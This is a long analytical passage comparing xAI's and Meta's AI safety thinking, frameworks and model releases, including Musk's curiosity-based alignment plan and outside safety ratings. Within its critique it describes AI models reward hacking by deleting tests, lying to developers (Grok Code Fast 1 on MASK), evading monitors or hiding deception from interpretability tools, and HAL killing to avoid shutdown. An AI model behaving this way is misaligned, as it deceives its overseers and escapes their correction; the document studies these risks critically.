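In November 2023, just after xAI announced Grok, Musk told Fridman why he had helped found OpenAI. He used to stay with Google co-founder Larry Page and talk with him about AI safety. According to Musk, Page did not care about it, at least at that time, and called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind and, by Musk's estimate, had about two-thirds of the world's AI researchers. OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google. Musk said he provided all of its early money, more than $40 million, and helped recruit its staff. He and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis competed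 for Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who changed his mind several times before joining OpenAI. Musk said that recruiting Sutskever ended his friendship with Page.

Musk told Fridman that the "open" in OpenAI's name stood for open source, and that the company had since become "closed source for maximum profit". Earlier that year, he had accused its engineers of "training AI to lie", The Daily Upside reported. He presented xAI as an answer to the complaint about lying, and his remarks about open source suggested that it might also answer the complaint about closed source and profit.

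Musk launched xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that called for a pause. He said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying at the launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic. He had been somewhat reluctant to work on AI.

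If others will build superintelligence anyway, a more careful company might improve the outcome. Musk had already tried this once. By his own account, he helped create OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, and eight years later he created xAI because he didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company added another competitor. This time Musk controls the company, so he is free to change its direction, but his colleagues can't do so without his approval.

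### Open after perhaps six months

Fridman asked Musk about the pros and cons of publishing models as a way to stop one company from dominating AI. Musk first said that really deep intelligence needs a lot of computing power, so nobody could run it on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet". When Fridman asked again, Musk said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing, biased towards open sourcing", perhaps after a slight delay, "I don't know, six months even". The transcript marks part of that answer as inaudible, but when Fridman summed it up as delayed open source, Musk agreed.

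This implies that xAI will usually publish a Grok model's weights about six months after people can first use it, or around May 2024 for the first Grok. "Biased towards" allows exceptions, and Musk didn't say whether the six months start when xAI launches a model or when it replaces that model. A lag of four or nine months would still be consistent with what he said, but a lag of two years or a series of models whose weights xAI never published would not.

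The delay would let xAI sell the model for six months without competition from free copies, and correct it if people found ways to misuse it. But it would also make publication a weaker check on a company that was pulling far ahead in AI. Musk told Fridman that xAI would more than double its computing power every couple of months for the next several months. At that rate, by the time xAI published a model, it would have at least eight times as much computing power as it had at the launch. Open models trail closed ones by three to ten months, according to the estimates from 2025 and 2026, so a leading model published after six months would be about as good as the open models people already had. Publishing it would therefore add little risk but also do little to spread power.

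Musk then questioned what publishing weights reveals, asking, "What is the source that is open?" He described a model as a giant file of numbers with very little code, and said most of the software work goes into separating good data from bad. He was right that the file doesn't show what data a company chose. Later in the interview he gave a much better example of openness: Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts. Musk said X publishes all of its code and data. Anyone can recompute a note and would notice tampering. Nobody can check Grok this way from its weights. Outsiders who suspect that xAI trained Grok to favour certain opinions can test its answers but can't trace them to the training data. Musk's doubt is a good argument for publishing the data too, but he didn't suggest that.

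### Curiosity as a safety plan

At xAI's launch, Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side, because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. In August 2024 he told Fridman that understanding the universe was the mission of xAI and Grok, according to Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*, a collection of quotations from the episode. He set out the whole theory in February 2026, when Patel interviewed him together with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe:

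1. xAI builds an AI whose goal is to understand the universe.
2. A deluded mind can't understand the universe, so the AI must be rigorously truth-seeking.
3. Understanding takes intelligence and probably consciousness, so the AI will want more of both, and more kinds of them.
4. An AI that is curious about everything will want to see what becomes of humanity, so it will preserve people and help them to expand.

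Patel said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate goals. Musk replied that the first one includes the others.

The theory assumes that xAI can give its AI the intended goal. Astral Codex Ten objects that training can only reward behaviour, and that many different goals lead to the same behaviour. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for acting curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned the goal of knowing everything about every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Every AI company faces this problem, and Musk's choice of goal doesn't avoid it.

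Curiosity is also hard to define. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, points out that people care far more about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about how many valence electrons carbon has. What people find interesting depends on what they value. To give an AI the right kind of curiosity, xAI would therefore have to solve much the same problem that Musk hoped to avoid by not programming morality.

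### Good physicists in terrible regimes

Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and reason carefully from true premises. He said physics would keep it honest, because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that Soviet and Nazi scientists had also discovered new physics. He could imagine a Grok that was excellent at physics but that he wouldn't want to become more powerful.

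Musk replied that those physicists had to seek the truth for their work to succeed, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. He gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was put on death row by the Nazis for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. "But then he helped them, right?" Patel asked. Musk answered that people who can't escape a system do their physics within it.

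The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but released him after about two weeks, and he went back to work on the V-2, which the German army fired at London and Antwerp. The example supports Patel, because von Braun's understanding of rockets did not protect the people they hit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that such regimes were largely content for their physicists to care about whether the rockets launched and to leave the targets to others.

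Musk uses "truth-seeking" both for having accurate beliefs and for telling people the truth, but a swindler needs accurate beliefs about his victim to deceive him. A rocket test can show that an AI's beliefs about rockets are accurate, but the AI could still be dishonest with the people who run it.

Physics can't settle most arguments about people either. In the 2023 interview, Fridman read out Grok's claim that Musk had paid a settlement to a man who sued him. Musk said that there was no settlement, that the man had lost in court, and that Grok had taken the error from the "conventional media". Court records can resolve that dispute, but on many political questions somebody has to decide which sources Grok should rely on, and at xAI that person is ultimately Musk. His question about whose morality to program is therefore also a question about whose judgement of the evidence to use.

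### What made HAL dangerous

Musk also argues that an AI becomes dangerous when people make it lie. In 2024 he told Fridman that whichever AI wins should be "a maximum truth seeking AI" that nobody forces to lie for political correctness or any other reason. Musk Wiki's *AI existential risk* paraphrases one of his examples, in which an AI that ranks misgendering someone as worse than nuclear war might reason that killing everyone would end misgendering.

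His favourite example is HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel 2001: A Space Odyssey. He told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, but also to keep them from learning what it was, so HAL concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Musk thought Clarke was warning people not to make an AI lie.

Zvi found this baffling, since in Musk's telling the AI does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. LeCun interpreted HAL similarly in 2019. The misgendering example has the same problem, because nobody in it lies. The AI in that example kills people because of its values, so making it more truthful wouldn't help.

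But Musk's account is closer to Clarke's than Zvi acknowledges. In the novel, HAL starts making mistakes under the strain of hiding the mission's purpose from the crew. It starts killing when the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which is Russell's point about the coffee robot. HAL might never have broken down if it had been honest with the crew, but it would have had the same motive to stop them if they had wanted to switch it off for some other reason.

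Musk's belief that lying makes an AI dangerous also conflicts with his support for open weights, because anyone who has Grok's weights can train it to lie. Neither interviewer brought up this conflict. In 2023 he could point to how much computing power a really intelligent model would need, but that protection is getting weaker, since three years later two desktop computers could hold Muse Spark Open.

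### More interesting than rocks

Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that humans were "more interesting than rocks". He expected robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but thought that many copies of one robot would add very little interest. He argued that killing everyone would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

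Musk's argument works only if the robots are all alike, and as Patel said, the AI could make a million different kinds. The argument requires people to be worth more to the AI than the best alternative use of the resources they take up, but Musk compared them with rocks and identical robots, which are poor alternatives.

Musk's stronger argument is that an AI with a whole galaxy to use would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, so even a slight interest in people might be enough to save them. But the dangerous time would come earlier, when Earth's land, power and factories are most of what the AI has. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not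 an efficient way to produce truths.

An AI might also find people interesting and still treat them horribly. Astral Codex Ten notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might scan everyone and study simulations instead, which would take fewer resources. Zvi adds that if the AI wants to know where humanity will go, it could most easily confirm the answer "nowhere".

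In 2024 Musk told Fridman that a superintelligence might also need people as "a source of will". But it isn't clear what human will would add to an AI that already has the goal of understanding the universe.

### Tests that an AI can cheat

Patel then turned to how companies train AI. They reward a model when its answer to a problem passes an automatic check, and the model may learn to pass without solving the problem, for example by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Patel said people can still catch it, but may not be able to when an AI designs a rocket engine that no human understands.

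Musk said that "reality is the best verifier" and expected future training to test designs and theories against the laws of physics, which can't be fooled. Patel objected that an AI could obey the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk replied that people already fool each other all the time.

A test firing would show that the engine works, but not necessarily that the design has no hidden switch or that the AI told the truth about how it got the design. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face passed a test against reality, since the attack worked. People who deceive each other usually face others of roughly equal ability, who have a fair chance of catching them, but Musk expects AI to be far more intelligent than people.

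Musk had a better reply when Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking. He wants "debuggers" that look inside a model, if necessary at the level of single neurons, and trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin in the training. He said Anthropic had done good work on this. He compared the task to finding the line of a program where somebody typed one equals sign instead of two, and thought it would be harder with AI but possible. This addresses Patel's objection, because an inspector could look for deception directly instead of judging only the finished product. Good debuggers would also resolve Musk's own doubt about open weights, since outsiders could use them to find out what the giant file of numbers does.

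Such tools can fail if developers train a model on what they show. A model rewarded whenever the tool finds no deception may learn to hide its deception from the tool. Zvi calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" and suspects Musk of wanting to use it. Musk didn't tell Patel that he would, but he didn't rule it out either. When Patel asked what he was waiting for before expanding the research a hundredfold, Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, then broke off to explain why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher". He never said how many of them worked on debuggers.

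### What the mission can promise without control

Musk told Patel that humans would not control anything "vastly more intelligent" than themselves. Patel had thought Musk was hinting at a future in which humans kept control. Musk had expressed a similar view in 2014, in remarks that The Daily Dot published, when he compared AI to a demon whose summoner is sure he can control it and said that this "doesn't work out".

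In 2024 Musk still hoped that Neuralink could help align AI with what people collectively want. He told Fridman that people put out less than one bit of information per second, averaged over a day, so an AI that communicates at terabits per second would feel as if it were talking to a tree. Implants would speed people up, but someone made a million times faster would still be about a million times slower than the AI, and a faster connection doesn't by itself make the AI obey.

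Without control over its AI, xAI can promise only that its mission will probably produce an AI that wants something compatible with human survival. If xAI gets the goal wrong, people may be unable to correct it. Astral Codex Ten recommends first building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI that was maximally curious from the start might not stop.

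For the mission to succeed, xAI would also have to give Grok the intended goal, that goal would have to lead Grok to protect people, and Grok would have to end up among the most powerful AIs. If each of these had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. The last condition also gives xAI a reason to race, because a safe Grok may not protect anyone if several other AIs are more powerful.

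People might not like the result even if the mission succeeded. Patel pointed out that humans, in trying to understand the universe, haven't helped chimpanzees to expand. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Musk expected Grok to treat humans better than that, and said he would tell it, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If Grok needs that instruction, curiosity alone isn't enough, and Musk is programming some morality after all.

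Musk was fairly modest about his claims with Patel, calling them "only probabilities" and saying that trying was better than not trying. Elsewhere he has been much more certain. Gary Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, quotes him as saying that rigorous adherence to truth is "the only way" to build safe AI.

The modest version is easier to defend. If someone is going to build superintelligence that nobody can control, its values matter enormously, and a love of truth is better than many alternatives. Patel thought it very implausible that humans would keep 99 percent of the control, and called Musk's outlook a reasonable philosophy. Astral Codex Ten echoes Musk's concern about programming one culture's morality into an AI, which might end moral progress. It calls understanding the universe an admirable goal but says it can't be the whole plan. The AI safety researcher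 Rob Bensinger, whom Zvi quotes, rejects the premise that someone is going to build superintelligence, because people could still press their governments for an international ban.

Honesty towards people would be valuable even if the rest of the theory failed. If an AI reliably told the truth, its developers could ask whether it had cheated on a test while they could still act on the answer. So if Musk means what he told Patel, xAI should be stricter than its competitors about whether Grok tells the truth, including when the truth is awkward for Musk. It should also spend heavily on tools for detecting when Grok doesn't.

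## Written safety policies and outside ratings

A month after Patel asked Zuckerberg for a written framework, Meta and xAI both promised to publish one. They were among sixteen companies that made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), with a deadline of February 2025. A safety framework should make a leader's views easier to test, because the company has to write down which AI abilities would worry it and how it would respond. Both companies more or less met the deadline, and both have since rewritten what they published.

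### Meta's framework of February 2025

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) listed three disasters it wanted to prevent in cybersecurity, such as fraud automated on a huge scale, and three involving chemical or biological weapons. It then worked backwards from each one to threat scenarios, or events that might be enough to cause it, and to the abilities a model would need. In one scenario, a model that has expert knowledge and can explain it to beginners enables small groups with low or moderate skill to carry out complex chemical and biological work.

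That is essentially Patel's smallpox example. In the framework, Meta gave the answer that Zuckerberg hadn't. It tied a decision to each of three risk levels, which it revised in April 2026.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. Develop with mitigations. |
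| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable all of it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

The 2025 version made Zuckerberg's 2024 condition more precise, since outsiders now knew roughly which abilities would count as a qualitative change. It was also stricter, because Meta would stop building a model that reached the critical level, while Zuckerberg had spoken only of not opening it.

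But the wording left Meta's executives a lot of discretion. Meta said a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Meta and a competitor had equally dangerous models, neither would strictly meet that definition. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, found the word "uniquely" unclear. It also objected that Meta had considered only misuse by people and not what AI agents might do, so the framework did not cover Patel's other example, a Llama that lies to its developers.

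Meta set no numerical limits either. It considered the science of evaluation too weak to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives, so senior decision-makers would make the final judgement. An unnamed "leadership team" would approve each release. A model that could carry out a whole scenario did not have to stay at the critical level, because Meta could look for other obstacles to the disaster, add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again. This is sensible if the obstacles are real, since someone with a recipe for a pathogen may still be unable to cause an epidemic, but it allowed Meta to change its criteria after seeing the result.

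### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced the first version of its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. In the announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous".

That is fair about the definition of danger. A model now reaches the high level if it could be a material factor in a threat scenario, even if other models could be too. In 2025, Meta listed a disaster only if nobody could cause it with existing tools, which might include other companies' AI. It now compares a model with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". This deals with a weakness of marginal risk, because a company can no longer excuse each dangerous model by pointing to the previous one.

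The labels for the consequences are softer. According to Meta's change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, since the 2025 version also let Meta resume work or release a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The new text is inconsistent about development. In one place, Meta will continue only when safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. In another, it may continue if the risks are within "acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define.

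The most important change for open weights is in how Meta must test a model before publishing it. Meta must now consider attackers who would train the model further, and must itself train it on dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become. Patel had asked for roughly this in 2024.

Meta also says that its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk together assign a model's risk level before any safeguards are in place, and that either of them can later approve or refuse deployment. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta made chief AI officer in 2025, is in charge of building the models and can also approve their release. Meta publishes its reasons in a report on each model. In the first, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged the risk acceptable for release in its Meta AI assistant.

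Some judgements now have numbers attached:

- **Hacking:** A model stays at the moderate level if, in every category of simple hacking puzzles, its chance of success within ten attempts is below 75 percent. This is quite a sensitive alarm. A model that solves a puzzle on only 13 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten about 75 percent of the time. A model that sets off the alarm counts as high-risk until harder tests are finished.
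- **Biology:** A model above the moderate level should refuse, or answer safely, at least 80 percent of the questions on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. Meta offers these figures as an illustration and may raise them.
- **Loss of control:** Meta looks more closely once a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. It then tests whether the model can do a senior research engineer's work, recognise that it is being tested and evade monitoring.

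The biology figures in Meta's example are surprisingly low. A model under attack could give unsafe answers to 60 percent of questions and still meet them, though Meta promises to look at other evidence too.

### xAI's drafts and its missed deadline

xAI met the Seoul date only with a draft. In the document, dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote its limits as "X%", with an example next to each.

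| Test | Example limit | Comparison given in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best models 35.4% |
| Knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 30% | Leading model 35% |
| Lying under pressure | 50% | None |

Every score the table gives for an existing model is over the limit. A Grok as capable as its competitors could have passed only by refusing questions or not knowing the answers. If xAI had adopted these limits, its policy would have been demanding.

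However, the draft applied only to models "not currently in development". That December, xAI (2025) disclosed that Grok 4 had begun training in about September 2024, so the draft did not cover the company's next flagship. Ten days after the first draft, xAI (2025) issued a second with the same placeholders. It also let Grok answer dangerous questions when the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search. This exception resembles Zuckerberg's comparison with Google.

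In its first draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, making it due by 10 May 2025. xAI missed that deadline, and the watchdog group the Midas Project pointed this out at the time (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The finished policy is dated 20 August, 102 days late, or three months late counting from the second draft, which repeated the promise. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it six months late, counting from the Seoul date in February. During the delay, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025).

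### Two limits, and then none

In the finished *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits that a model has to meet before deployment:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a collection that xAI put together with SecureBio.
- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. The testers ask a model something neutrally to find out what it believes, and then put it in a situation where it has a reason to say something else. A mistake made in ignorance doesn't count as a lie.

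Unlike the numbers in the draft, the biology limit measures how often Grok answers dangerous questions. xAI still planned to test Grok on virology and laboratory protocols but set no limits on the results, so a model with any level of virology knowledge could meet the policy if it seldom shared it. This offers some protection for a closed model, but not against someone who keeps asking. If each question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, someone who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of at least one answer. The limit offers very little protection for open weights, because users can remove the refusals and run the model without xAI's filters. The policy has no separate test that a model must pass before xAI publishes its weights.

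xAI was also vague about what happens when a model exceeds a limit. In the drafts it had called safeguards adequate only if the model stayed within the stated limits. It dropped that sentence in August but kept another, which allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh the risk that a test has revealed. It also turned promises into options. In February xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but by August it "may notify" them if it decided that this was warranted.

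Gallagher reports that about a week after setting the honesty limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied in 71.9 percent of cases on MASK, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the policy contains no such exception. Coding is also an odd use to exempt, since a coding agent acts on a computer by itself and can do more damage than a chatbot. Grok 4.1 Thinking later lied in 49 percent of cases, just inside the limit.

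In December 2025, xAI rewrote the policy to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The company kept both limits, added reviews before deployment, and assigned "risk owners" to audit whether it followed its rules. xAI did not name the risk owners or say whether they could stop a release.

In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both limits and stopped naming tests. It now estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks "acceptable" with a margin of safety. On paper this is stricter in some ways, because it covers development as well as release and drops the clause about benefits. But xAI doesn't say how large the margin is, how much risk it would accept, or who decides. Gallagher could show that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the 2025 policy because that policy contained a number. California's law requires companies to follow the frameworks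 they publish, but it would be much harder to prove that xAI had broken this one.

### Whether the policy fits Musk's odds

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but someone comparing the two companies' current policies without their names would probably attribute that estimate to Meta's founder. Meta's former chief scientist, Yann LeCun, for years called the idea of AI escaping human control ridiculous, yet within months of his departure Meta had published specific tests for it. In every version of its policy since August 2025, xAI has described such scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

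The February 2025 drafts addressed Musk's fears more directly. They included possible tests of whether a model prefers outcomes that give it power and whether it would resist changes to its values, again with example limits. xAI left these out in August, so lying became the only behavior related to loss of control that had a limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Musk could disagree, since he thinks forcing an AI to lie is what makes it dangerous, and developers do need honest answers to correct a model. But on that theory, a limit that permits lying in 49 percent of cases is extremely loose, even for a test designed to provoke lies.

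For ten months, xAI probably still had a stricter rule on honesty than Meta, as Musk's views would predict, although xAI ignored its rule almost at once and later withdrew it. One of Meta's example limits is a score of at least 40 percent on MASK. If the score is the share of answers without a lie, this limit would permit lying in up to 60 percent of cases. It also applies only to models that have already reached certain abilities.

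xAI does more about lying than measure it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), another model judges Grok's behavior during training, and xAI lowers the reward when that behavior is harmful. This could make Grok more honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the training. xAI itself warned in August 2025 that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may act differently if it recognises one. Those are real difficulties, and every company has them. But for someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, bad tests are a reason to pay for better ones and to leave a wide margin in the meantime.

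### A dangerous biology model under both policies

Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. With its safeguards on, the model gives dangerous answers to 4 percent of ordinary questions and to half of those that use known tricks. After someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, it answers all of them.

Under Meta's 2026 framework, the model would go through these steps:

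1. Testers examine it without safeguards. They conclude that it could substantially help a small group with moderate skill, so the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk rate it high.
2. Meta restricts access to the weights, adds refusals and filters, and tests again. The model is safe on 96 percent of ordinary questions and 50 percent of the tricky ones, which is better than Meta's example figures of 80 and 40.
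3. If the other evidence also looks good, either executive can approve the model for use in the Meta AI assistant.
4. If Meta wants to publish the weights, it has to assume that attackers will retrain the model. The refusals then count for nothing and the risk is high again. Meta must keep the model closed unless it has a safeguard that survives retraining, such as leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

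The last step turns Zuckerberg's concession to Patel into a rule. Meta's 2025 framework would probably have rated the model high too, but it listed fine-tuning as a safeguard and didn't discuss attackers who might use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. The new rule still depends on judgement, especially in the first step, where Meta's executives decide whether the help is substantial. If they rated the model moderate, Meta could publish it.

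xAI's policy of August 2025 would have led somewhere else:

1. xAI measures what the model knows about virology. It scores very well, which doesn't trigger anything because these tests have no limit.
2. The model answers 4 percent of the restricted questions. That is under 1 in 20, so it passes.
3. xAI deploys it behind filters. If the model had answered 8 percent, it would have failed, and xAI could have improved the filters, offered the model only to trusted customers, or decided that the benefits outweighed the risk.
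4. If xAI later wants to publish the weights, the policy requires no further test.

Under its current framework, xAI would assess the model's biological risk, estimate its probability and severity, and publish the model if it found the result acceptable. Nobody outside the company can predict that decision, because a manager could use this process to justify either publishing the model or keeping it closed forever, depending on how cautious they were.

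### Outside ratings

The most detailed recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Up to 3 June, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

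| Area | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D |

Anthropic ranked first, Meta fourth, up from sixth the previous winter, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. The institute credited Meta with explaining its threat scenarios in more detail, but also listed it among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breached limit to a deployment decision and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's D for its framework must refer to the older policy, because the version without numbers appeared four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

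The institute seems to take the danger at least as seriously as Musk does, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he signed. But a company's score on its index depends partly on whether the company cooperates with the institute and shares its outlook. One indicator is whether a company engaged with the survey, which Meta answered and xAI apparently didn't. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The index also covers whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is hard for anyone who publishes weights, however carefully they choose what to publish.

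Other, less detailed ratings reached similar conclusions. In February 2025 the Midas Project found that both Meta and xAI had fallen short of parts of their Seoul promises, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). That July the French non-profit SaferAI, which compares frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave Meta 22 percent and xAI 18 percent, while Anthropic scored highest at 35 percent. xAI had published only drafts of its framework by then, and the four-point gap is too small to show much about how the two companies behave.

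A 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on voluntary commitments to the White House. Meta had signed them and xAI had not, so the scores can't settle the comparison between the two. The researchers relied on public evidence, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their weights from theft. These large technology companies probably had some security but hadn't described it, which shows how heavily such scores depend on disclosure.

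A low score can therefore mean that a company is careless or secretive, and a well-written policy can earn credit even if nobody follows it. xAI's honesty limit would have looked good to a reader who didn't know about Grok Code Fast 1. The ratings are better evidence of whether outsiders could catch a company breaking its commitments, and xAI's low marks seem deserved on that question.

xAI had not answered AI Lab Watch's criticism when it appeared. On its page *Trust & Safety*, the company describes itself as actively hiring safety researchers and publishing detailed model cards, but it doesn't mention any of the ratings.

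## Meta's releases from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta's safety framework leaves the final decision on a release to its executives, so the company's releases show better than the framework how Meta applies Zuckerberg's two conditions. Meta published the weights of its main Llama models until April 2025. A year later it withheld the weights of its next flagship, and in October 2026 it published the weights of a version of that flagship.

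| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | Licence | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | For approved researchers | Non-commercial | To help researchers study language models |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Open | Meta's own, with the 700 million user limit | The benefits outweighed the risks |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Open | Same limit | Outside improvements would help Meta too |
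| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8 to 405 billion | Open | Same limit, but users may train other models on its output | Openness is safer and suits Meta's business |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion (17 billion active in each) | Open | Same limit | To make an open model the industry's leader |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | About 2 trillion | Unreleased | None | Still in training when announced |
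| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed | None | None in the launch-day safety post |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 | Open models empower people and prevent centralisation |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion active) | Open | Muse Model License | Everyone should have access to the best models |

### From Llama to Behemoth

Fortune dates Meta's open-weight models from February 2023, although the first Llama was only for researchers. When Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, Zuckerberg called it "an inflection point in the industry" and said he expected most developers to start using mainly open models. Dataconomy later recalled that his letter about openness predicted that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. In January 2025, when Meta reported its quarterly results, he said that Llama 3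 had been meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this remark and the one about an inflection point on his blog.

Llama 4 was not the leading model. Meta had advertised Maverick's high score on LM Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers from different models, but the score came from a specially tuned version, not the one developers could download. Zuckerberg told Patel that it had been relatively easy to tune a version that would be "way at the top", and that the published version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. Kahn (2026) still mentioned the episode a year later in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

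Meta announced Behemoth at the same time but never released it. We can learn little from this about either of Zuckerberg's conditions, because Meta didn't sell access to Behemoth or call it dangerous. The most likely explanation is that it wasn't good enough to justify the cost of running it.

### The July 2025 letter

Zuckerberg published his letter on superintelligence at the end of July 2025, when Meta had no new flagship model to open or withhold. In it, he warned of novel safety concerns and promised to be careful about what Meta opened. Right after that promise, he returned to the case for openness, writing that a free society should aim to empower people as much as possible.

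In 2024 he had told Patel that Meta would hold back if a model changed in kind. In the letter, he wrote as though such a change was coming, but he didn't say what the novel concerns were. One danger he did mention was that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". That danger depends on what companies use AI for, and keeping the weights private would not reduce it.

A news article on the letter, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, pointed out that a company can make money more easily from a closed model. It cited Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way a release would for companies that sell access to their models. The article suggested that he made this claim before Meta felt it was falling behind and its executives became obsessed with beating GPT-4. That chronology is slightly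 off, since the article dates the obsession to the development of Llama 3, which was already out when he made the claim. But the article was right that his argument held only as long as Meta didn't want to sell access too.

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In its safety post that day, Meta said that its standards applied to all frontier models, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed". An API lets other companies' software use a model. Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured, and found that the model was not autonomous enough to be hard to control. It did not say that releasing the weights publicly would be dangerous.

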